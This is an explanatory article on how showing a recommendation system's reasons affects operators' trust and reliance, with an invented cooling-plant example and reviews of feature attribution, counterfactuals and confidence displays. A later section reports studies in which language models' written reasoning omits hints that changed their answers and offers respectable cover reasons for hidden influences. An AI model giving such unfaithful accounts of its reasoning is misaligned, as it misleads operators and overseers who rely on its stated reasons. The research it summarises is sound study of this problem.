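# How seeing a recommendation system's reasoning shapes operators' trust and the division of work between person and machine

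## Operators, recommendations and three ways to divide the work

In plants, vehicles, inspection lines and clinics, software often proposes what to do next and a person decides whether to do it. Researchers have studied such arrangements since the 1970s. A recurring difficulty is that the proposals are sometimes wrong and the person has to notice when. A popular remedy is to show the reasons behind each proposal, in the hope that the person will learn where the software is reliable, follow it there and overrule it elsewhere, so that the two together do better than either alone.

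### Who decides

An *operator* is the person responsible for a process who can accept or override what a system recommends. For example, a shift engineer in a paper mill is responsible for the moisture of the paper and can adjust the valves for the steam that dries it, regardless of what the system recommends.

A *recommendation system* is software that proposes an action or judgement and leaves the decision to the operator. On an inspection line, for instance, a program examines a photograph of each metal casting and marks some as cracked, and the inspector decides which to scrap. Online shops use the same name for software that suggests products, but a customer who ignores a suggestion puts nothing at risk and doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone.

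Operator and system can divide the work in three ways. Under *manual control*, the operator decides every case without the system, as when a radiologist reads a chest X-ray with the software switched off. Under *full autonomy*, the system decides and acts in every case without the operator, as when an automatic controller starts and stops the pumps in an unstaffed pumping station. In *advisory mode*, the system recommends and the operator decides. For example, a flight-planning program proposes a new route around a storm, and the captain flies it or picks another.

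Engineers have long placed these arrangements on a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and a scale of ten levels of automation is named after Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 10 the computer acts without consulting anyone. Advisory mode covers levels 4 and 5. The step from level 5 to level 6 is large because an inattentive operator blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

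A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore asked which functions designers should automate as well as how far. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their work. For example, an inspector who reviews castings that a program has marked has a different job from one who searches for cracks.

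### Trust is a belief, reliance an action

*Trust* is the operator's belief that the system will do well in a given situation. *Reliance* is whether the operator follows the recommendation. The two do not always match. A captain may trust the route planner but reject tonight's route because she has no time to check it. An inspector who has little trust in the crack detector may still accept its marks at the end of a long shift because he is too tired to check them.

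In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See explained how trust leads to reliance. They used a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude, meaning an evaluation that involves feeling, and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Other researchers treat trust as a probability, the operator's estimate of how reliable the system is in a certain kind of situation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a model of this sort. Anyone who wants to compare an operator's trust with a system's success rate needs the probability definition, because a feeling can't be directly compared with a percentage.

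A survey in which operators report that they trust a system is weak evidence about what they do with its advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with a prediction from software that was right about 11 of them, and then filled in a questionnaire about trust. The correlation between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the software was 0.25, which means that one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, because a participant whose own opinions happen to match the software's will often agree with it without trusting it. But half the participants gave their own answer first, so the researchers could also count how often these people switched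 after a disagreement, and the correlation with reported trust was again 0.25. The stakes were imaginary and participants didn't learn the right answers during the task, so trust and reliance may be more closely related for an operator with years on the same plant.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Much of the vocabulary for problems in how people use automation dates from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

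False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose a pump fails in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches every failure but also sounds in 1% of the healthy hours. In a thousand hours the operator hears about eleven alarms, and ten of them are false. Although the alarm is 99% accurate, an operator who stops responding to it may be acting reasonably.

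Lee and See collected cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were supervising a machine already at work, which differs from weighing advice before anything happens, and much of the older evidence on misuse comes from this kind of supervision.

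The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 involved something closer to advice. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon, and the flight computer listed the beacons that matched. The crew treated the first one as a recommendation, although the list was not quite that, and selected it. The beacon was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft, which began to turn towards it and shortly afterwards hit a mountain.

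Misuse and disuse can both appear on much the same task. Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. When students saw the answer from a "contrast detector" first, they erred on 27% of the photographs that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right. This gap suggests misuse, because students who ignored the detector would have erred about equally on both, provided that its mistakes did not fall on the harder photographs. In related experiments, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own.

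Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events. They may be right, but the measure also changed, from answers on single pictures to one choice about whose record to bet on. In one experiment, only 23% of the participants justified their choice by writing that they trusted the detector less than themselves, so distrust was at most part of the explanation.

Later studies mostly count single decisions. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's own judgement, the system's output and the final decision were right in each case. When person and system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the final decision can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

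| Operator's own judgement | Recommendation | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct acceptance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct override |

Such counts rely on hindsight, which can be unfair to the operator. Someone who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will be counted as overrelying on it once per hundred cases, even though always following it may have been the best available policy. Dzindolet and colleagues instead classify reliance as misuse only where ignoring the aid would have produced better results.

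The usual proposal for protecting operators from both errors is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's real reliability across situations. Lee and See use *resolution* to describe how sharply trust separates different levels of capability. If a route planner succeeds on 98% of clear days and 60% of stormy ones, a captain who estimates 85% and 80% has noticed the difference but badly underestimated it. Trust can also be more or less *specific*. It may apply to one function or to the whole system, and it may follow changes from hour to hour or only over the long run. An operator who knows the planner's average success rate exactly still cannot tell from that alone whether tonight's route is bad.

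### The broken leg

All this assumes that the operator sometimes knows better than the system. This can happen even when the system is good, because the operator may have *contextual knowledge*, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula built on past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But this week he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero.

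Meehl asked whether formulas or clinicians predict better when there are only a few possible outcomes and both work from the same data, and he concluded that formulas do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, one point for each, and the totals predicted who would break parole at least as well as either of two prison psychiatrists. In a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons, mechanical rules did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6%.

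The requirement of equal data matters most for operators because broken-leg cases violate it. An engineer who knows that a colleague took a valve apart this morning has a fact that the software never received. Meehl's evidence that formulas combine the same facts more accurately than people do does not settle who should decide in that case.

It does not give the decision to the engineer either. Meehl accepted that clinicians may spot exceptions, but insisted on judging their guesses by average success, like everyone else's. Recht considers this scoring rule central, because a statistical rule built to maximise average success wins almost by definition when that is the measure. The check is also useful in practice, because people can easily imagine a broken leg where there is none. Suppose an observer overrides the formula on ten Fridays, twice because Glotz really has a broken leg and eight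 times on a worthless hunch. He corrects the two predictions and perhaps one of the eight by luck, but spoils about seven that were right.

Campagner and colleagues state the broken-leg condition formally. Let *x* mean that a patient has a disease, *a* that the algorithm reports it and *h* that the human does, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The condition is then

Pr(*x* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *h*) > 0 and Pr(¬*x* ∧ *a* ∧ ¬*h*) > 0.

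The condition is that the human sometimes catches a disease that the algorithm misses and sometimes clears a healthy patient whom the algorithm flags. This is a very weak condition, because any probability above zero is enough. It guarantees that the human has something to add, but it doesn't guarantee that letting the human override the algorithm will help on balance.

### A chain with four links

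The case for showing reasons can now be put as a chain of causes.

1. The system shows its reasons. *Transparency* means showing the operator what the system aims at, what it considered, why it recommends an action and what it expects to follow. An *explanation* is the particular reasons displayed for one recommendation, in whatever form.
2. The operator learns from them where the system is reliable and where it is not.
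3. The operator uses this knowledge on single recommendations, accepting some and overriding others.
4. The joint performance of operator and system changes, for the better if the earlier links have held.

Lee and See give some grounds for expecting the first two links to hold. They distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: what the automation has achieved so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A record of past success covers only the first, and trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. An operator who also understands how the software works can infer something about how it will perform in conditions where he has never seen it run. Operators could use the information this way, but a busy one may not read the reasons, or may find them persuasive when they are wrong.

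The last link should be judged by the strict standard of *complementarity*, sometimes called synergy, which means that operator and system together perform better than either does alone. Advisory mode therefore has to outperform both manual control and full autonomy. Comparing it only with the unaided operator is common and can make a system look better than it is. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time, and final accuracy over all participants was 73%, the same as the software's accuracy alone.

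### An invented cooling plant

An invented example, figures included, helps to distinguish the links. A plant supplies chilled water to a group of buildings. Over a season, its software makes 1,000 recommendations, such as starting a second chiller or lowering the water temperature by a degree. It makes 900 of them in ordinary conditions and 100 in unusual ones, such as when a technician has shut a pump for maintenance or a faulty sensor reads three degrees too high.

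| Conditions | Recommendations | System right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 80% |
| Unusual | 100 | 40% | 85% |

The system's percentages are for full autonomy, in which every recommendation goes straight to the machinery, while the operator's are for manual control, in which he decides without seeing any recommendation. In ordinary conditions, the right answer depends on small trade-offs among dozens of readings, and the software does better. In unusual conditions, the right answer often depends on one fact, such as the closed pump, which no sensor reports but the operator heard about at the morning handover. The system doesn't label cases as ordinary or unusual, so the operator has to work that out himself.

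## What the system can show, and how each kind of reason is produced

What the screen shows affects how well the operator of the cooling plant can tell ordinary cases from unusual ones. If the software recommends starting the second chiller on a hot afternoon, the screen could show only that recommendation, or it could also show the goal, the readings behind the recommendation, the expected result or a paragraph of reasons. Software produces each of these in a different way.

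### Three levels of transparency

Designers often start from the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army. *Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing environment. The engineer Mica Endsley had divided it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues matched each step with a level of information about the software's plans.

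| SAT level | What the operator sees | Cooling plant, 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Current state, goals and proposed action | Keep the water at 7 °C for the least electricity. One chiller is running. Start the second. |
| 2. Rationale | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | Expected cooling load at 15:00: 1,250 kW. Capacity of one chiller: 1,200 kW. |
| 3. Projected outcome | Predicted consequences, chance of success, uncertainty | With the second chiller, the water stays at 7 °C. Without it, the water reaches 8 °C by 16:00, give or take half a degree. |

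The operator can catch a different kind of mistake at each level. If a laboratory in one of the buildings needs water at 5 °C today, he can see at level 1 that the goal is wrong. If he knows that the first chiller has been running below its rated capacity since the spring, he can correct the figure of 1,200 kW at level 2. If the buildings will be empty by four o'clock, he may look at level 3 and decide that one degree doesn't matter.

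In Endsley's account each step builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues thought some displays could work without all three levels. An operator with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who sees the workings of an unreliable system should trust it less. They expected the additional reading to increase the operator's workload, although software can offset some of that increase by calculating the projections.

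In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used the SAT model to design a display for an experiment. Participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, and a program recommended one of them. The sparse version of the display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The full version also showed a bar chart of the scores and which vehicle the program rated better on each of the three criteria. Symbols on the bars marked the factors in the calculation, such as rain, with the amount each added or subtracted.

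### The list of inputs

When the program in this experiment overlooked a relevant factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the chart but still visible on the map, so a participant could notice the omission without following the calculation. The list of inputs is therefore worth treating as a separate kind of transparency from the reasoning, even though the SAT model puts both at level 2. Operators can use the list to check whether the system has taken into account the facts they know.

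Suppose the cooling software's three inputs are the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the number of people in the buildings. The operator knows that the afternoon is very hot and that a technician has shut the pump that serves the second chiller. Temperature is one of the inputs, so the recommendation already reflects the heat, and he would count it twice if he leaned further towards starting the chiller because of it. The state of the pump is not an input, so he has a reason to stop and think.

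The list can also reveal an input that the system should not be using. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a planning system that displays the three constraints behind its plan. Operators who know from intelligence reports that one constraint no longer matters can tell the system to ignore it. Without the display, they might never realise that this constraint was making the plan worse.

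A list of inputs doesn't show whether they are accurate, so a thermometer that reads three degrees too high looks the same on it as a sound one. A fact missing from the list may also have reached the system indirectly, as when a flow meter's reading reflects the closed pump. The system can also miss a fact and still recommend the right option. On a tenth of the trials in which the program in Tatasciore and colleagues' study recommended the right vehicle, it had missed or miscalculated a factor, but not by enough to change the choice. The researchers included these trials to discourage participants from rejecting the advice as soon as they spotted any error.

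### Feature attribution

An operator who knows the system's inputs may still want to know how it used them. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanations from explainable AI (XAI) by the user's question they answer: why, why not, how, how to get a different result, and what else is similar. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the others, engineers use *post-hoc* methods, which probe a finished model from outside. An explanation can be *local*, covering one recommendation, or *global*, covering the model's overall behaviour.

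*Feature attribution* answers "why" by dividing a prediction among the inputs, or features. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Say the plant's software predicts the cooling load in kilowatts like this:

load = 130 + 25 × temperature + 0.5 × people + 2 × humidity

The system recommends a second chiller whenever the predicted load exceeds 1,200 kW. To calculate how much each input contributed to today's prediction, it compares today's inputs with those of a reference day, here a typical one, and multiplies each difference by that input's weight.

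| Input | Typical day | Today | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 24 | 30 | +6 | 25 | +150 kW |
| People | 600 | 500 | −100 | 0.5 | −50 kW |
| Humidity (%) | 50 | 60 | +10 | 2 | +20 kW |

The model predicts 1,130 kW for the typical day. The contributions add up to +120 kW, which gives today's 1,250 kW. The operator can see that the heat accounts for the recommendation and that having fewer people in the buildings counts slightly against it.

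The result depends on the choice of reference. Compared with a July afternoon of 29 °C, today's temperature contributes only 25 kW, although neither the model nor the weather has changed. Two displays can therefore show different reasons for the same recommendation and both be correct.

In a more complex model, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no fixed weight to multiply by. Suppose that heat alone adds 100 kW to the predicted load and humidity alone adds 20 kW, but together they add 180 kW. The extra 60 kW has to be divided between them. *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, do this by averaging the amount each input adds over every order in which the inputs could change from typical to today's values. If heat changes first, it adds 100 kW and humidity then adds 80. If humidity changes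 first, it adds 20 kW and heat then adds 160. The averages are 130 kW for heat and 50 kW for humidity, which add up to 180. For a linear model, the order makes no difference and the method reproduces the table above. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

An attribution describes the model, which may have learned correlations, while the operator thinks in causes. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European project on pulp mills, mines and power plants, identifies this mismatch as a difficulty for control-room staff. In the cooling plant, the weight on people may partly reflect the kitchens and computers that run on busy days. If so, sending 100 people home would not save the full 50 kW. An attribution also cannot assign any weight to the closed pump, because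 the pump's state is not an input to the model.

### Heatmaps, counterfactuals and past cases

A *heatmap* is feature attribution for pictures. To make one for the crack detector on an inspection line, software can cover a small patch of the photograph, run the detector again and record how far its crack score falls. It repeats this across the whole picture and colours each patch by the size of the drop. If covering a patch near the rim cuts the score from 0.92 to 0.30, that patch turns bright red. The map shows the inspector where to look, but not what the detector responded to, because a crack, a scratch and a shadow can all turn the same patch red. It is also of little help with cracks that the detector missed, since it doesn't highlight those areas.

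A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the recommendation. In the linear model, the predicted load would have to fall by 50 kW, which would happen if the temperature were 28 °C or if there were 100 fewer people in the buildings. For a complex model, software has to search among nearby inputs for a change that works. An operator who knows that the thermometer reads three degrees too high can use the explanation without understanding the model. The true temperature is 27 °C, so the system should have recommended leaving the second chiller off.

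A recommendation usually has many counterfactuals, and the software has to select which to display. Counterfactuals also describe changes to the model's inputs rather than to the plant. For example, putting a bag of ice on the thermometer would reverse the recommendation, but the buildings would still need as much cooling as before.

*Similar past cases* show the operator what happened last time conditions were like today's. The software compares today's readings with those of every stored case and displays the closest matches. It may also show what the operator did and how it turned out. The EXPLAIN Project included this in a prototype for a mine's flotation plant, which separates minerals from ore. Past successes could help operators in a similar situation, but the prototype confused some of them by drawing the old trends over the current ones. A more basic weakness is that the software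 compares only what it records. An afternoon last August with the same temperature, humidity and number of people would look like a perfect match, even though both pumps were open that day.

### Stated confidence

Many systems can show operators their confidence in a recommendation as a number, such as "90% confident", or as a band around a forecast. The number often comes from the model's scores for the available options, which engineers adjust against past results. The number is *calibrated* if about 90% of the recommendations marked "90%" are right.

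A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless for picking out bad advice. In the invented season, the cooling software was right in 855 of 900 ordinary cases and 40 of 100 unusual ones, or 89.5% overall. If it showed "89.5%" beside every recommendation, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator couldn't tell which cases were unusual. To help, the figure has to drop when a pump is shut, which it can do only if the closure shows up in the data.

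Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, distinguish confidence from transparency because confidence describes statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into how the system works. They also distinguish it from uncertainty about the inputs. A rating of "somewhat confident" gives the operator a reason to check but, unlike a note that fog may affect a vehicle's speed, doesn't identify what to check.

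### Written reasoning and the problem of faithfulness

A language model can give its reasons in sentences. It generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. *Reasoning models* first write a long working text, called a chain of thought, and then the answer that the user sees. A user can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Written reasons can address almost any question an operator might ask, including follow-up questions, which charts handle badly. But the way the model generates text does not guarantee that the reasons it gives describe how it reached the answer.

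An explanation is *faithful* if the displayed reason actually produced the recommendation. The table for the linear model is faithful because the software used the weights it shows to make the prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods, as simple models fitted to imitate a complex model around a single case. The imitation can be wrong, so these methods don't guarantee faithfulness. Past cases shown as reasons may have played no part in the recommendation. If a language model writes up a recommendation that a separate program produced, its text is guesswork unless it has access to that program's calculation.

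An explanation's faithfulness is also separate from whether the recommendation is right. A system can reach the right recommendation and display a false reason for it, or give a faithful account of a bad calculation. The EXPLAIN Project advises developers to evaluate the two separately, and notes that operators often don't distinguish the model from the software that explains it.

One way to check a written reason is to make the change it describes and run the model again. If a language model's explanation is that it would have left the second chiller off at 28 °C, an engineer can enter 28 °C and see whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and counts an explanation as faithful if the suggested change reverses the model's answer. One run may not be enough, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for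 identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

### How completely reasoning models state their reasons

The best-known experiments give a model a reason to choose an answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment with more models.

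Young gave 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. One of the six only reordered the options. The other five added text, and they changed the model's answer to the wrong option in 10,276 runs. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Across hints, it ranged from 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for an answer key obtained without permission.

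These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different procedure for classifying the same 10,276 texts gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a system will leave out a reason in daily use. They do show that a fluent explanation can omit the factor that decided the answer, and that this happens often enough to matter.

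An operator may also see less than the researchers did, because many products show the final answer and hide or shorten the working text. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts case by case and reports that, in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the working text mentioned the hint and the final answer omitted it. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

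Newer models may use planted hints less often. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used them "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which made the company's tests less informative. When a model ignores a hint, researchers can't tell whether it would have admitted using one. The post nevertheless argues that the method still mostly works.

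Plant software gets most of its information from logs and sensors, and the source of a fact seems to affect whether it appears in the reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in records returned by a software tool. When the answer followed the preference, the decision to follow it appeared in the reasoning less often if the clue came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. Clues that the models had to infer from raw records were also missing from the reasoning more often than plain summaries. Political preferences are very different from pump pressures, so the size of the gap may not be the same in a plant, but designers would do well to test for it.

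The working text can affect the answer, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into this text as three models answered 50 questions, such as a request to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without an insertion, the expected name appeared in over 99% of answers. When the researchers inserted an absurd reason to avoid that name, it appeared in 8% to 26%, depending on the model. Asked why they had left the name out, the models disclosed the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases and mostly gave respectable reasons instead, such as the need to cover several fields. Disclosure rose to between 14% and 71% when the inserted reason was milder and more plausible. For an operator, this suggests that text written before the answer is better evidence of what shaped it than an explanation requested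 afterwards.

Even a model's complete written reasoning does not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and measured a step's importance by how much adding it changed the proportion of runs that reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that it might have misplaced point A. Although the two remarks read much alike, the first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than guessing but fell well short of what was achievable.

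Planted reasons are artificial, and unfaithful reasoning is rarer without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models produced plausible arguments for "yes" both times, at rates of up to 13%, but the rate for Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, was 0.04%.

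For operators, an explanation need not be a perfect record of the computation if it helps them predict what the system will do next. Mayne and colleagues measured exactly this. A model answered a question, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

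gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outside observer lacks.

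But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle implied that it would continue straight ahead again.

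## How operators learn where the system is reliable

An explanation covers one recommendation, but to know when to trust a system, operators have to judge how it performs over many. They can count how often its recommendations turn out right, or they can learn how it reaches them and work out where it will probably fail. Counts are useful only if operators group similar cases, and understanding the system helps them choose the groups. They still need the counts to know how often the system fails.

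### Counting successes and failures

Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much an operator could learn from counting. Suppose the operator of the cooling plant has no idea at first how good the software is and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each time he finds out whether a recommendation was right, he gives more weight to the success rates that made this result likely. The arithmetic reduces to a short formula for the chance that the next recommendation is right:

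estimate = (number right + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

Before any cases, the estimate is 50%. Now suppose that he has seen 100 recommendations, of which 90 were right.

| Tally | Cases | Right | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 100 | 90 | 91/102 = 89% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary | 90 | 86 | 87/92 = 95% | 95% |
| Unusual | 10 | 4 | 5/12 = 42% | 40% |

An operator who keeps a single tally of how often the software is right applies the same 89% to every case, so he trusts it slightly too little on most days and far too much when a pump is shut. If he splits the same 100 cases into two tallies, one for ordinary days and one for days when a pump is shut, both of his estimates come close to the truth.

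The estimate for unusual conditions is much less certain, however. Given these results, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 89% and 98% in ordinary conditions, and between 17% and 69% in unusual ones. Even at the end of the season, after 100 unusual cases with 40 right, the 95% range for unusual conditions is still 31% to 50%. The operator learns even more slowly about a condition that occurs once in 100 recommendations. After one success the estimate is 67%, after one failure it is 33%, and the next case may be weeks away. But he may not need a precise estimate. He is right in 85% of unusual cases himself, so ten cases are enough to suggest that the software does worse.

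### What the reasons add

In practice, the operator has to find the groups himself. He might sort his cases by time of day, weekday, weather, cooling load, number of chillers running and whether a pump is shut. Even if each of these has only two values, they divide 100 cases into 64 groups, averaging fewer than two cases each. The ten failures will cluster somewhere by chance, and he could easily conclude that the software is less reliable on a particular weekday when it isn't.

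The reasons on the screen can narrow the operator's search for conditions in which the system is unreliable. If he sees that the inputs don't include the state of the pumps, he has reason to keep a separate tally for days when a pump is shut, even before the software has made a mistake of this kind. He still needs the tally because the list of inputs doesn't show how often the omission leads to a wrong recommendation.

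*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) provides some evidence from British railways that understanding matters outside the laboratory. It studied signallers who work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets the routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. ARS acts without the signallers' approval and doesn't show which route it will set next, so they supervise it rather than receive advice from it. They can set a route before ARS does, or block ARS on a stretch of track. A researcher observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS, for 90 minutes at a time and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system.

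Signallers agreed that ARS performs well when trains run normally, but many strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Those who seldom intervened were more likely than those who often did to agree that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, but the two groups' ratings of its competence didn't differ.

The comparison is fragile because the two groups had only eight and five signallers. Balfe and colleagues found nine significant differences across the 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, when chance alone would produce about three. Signallers may also leave the system alone and say they understand it because they like it. The researchers counted interventions without judging whether each was needed, so the result links understanding to less intervention, but not necessarily to better intervention.

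### Mental models of a system's errors

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how something works. A mental model of when a system errs helps an operator decide whether to accept or override its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how people acquire one. The researchers paid online workers to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line. A program called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the worker either accepted its answer or overrode it by clicking a "compute" button. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and overriding paid nothing. The workers could not judge the objects themselves because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so to do well they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

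One worker's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin, the system, erred on all small circles. After a costly mistake, she learned to override it on small red circles, but she still made mistakes on small blue ones. She then learned to override it on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only after that began to override it on small circles of any colour. She made most of her wrong choices in the first 45 rounds.

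Each version of the game had 25 workers. They scored higher when all of Marvin's errors followed one combination of two features, such as red and square, than when the errors followed two such combinations. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew. When Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the combination and never on the others, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, which may make learning look easier than it was.

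The cooling software resembles the version that workers hardly learned, because it errs in both unusual cases (60%) and ordinary ones (5%). Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore be very different to work with. If designers have to choose, a system whose errors follow a simple rule may serve the operator better, even if it is slightly less accurate.

### How estimates change with experience

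*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that most earlier research measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. That method can't show how trust changes from one case to the next. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, followed 200 people through 50 cases each. Participants watched moving dots for one second and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

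| Stated confidence | Accuracy, cases 1–10 | Accuracy, cases 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

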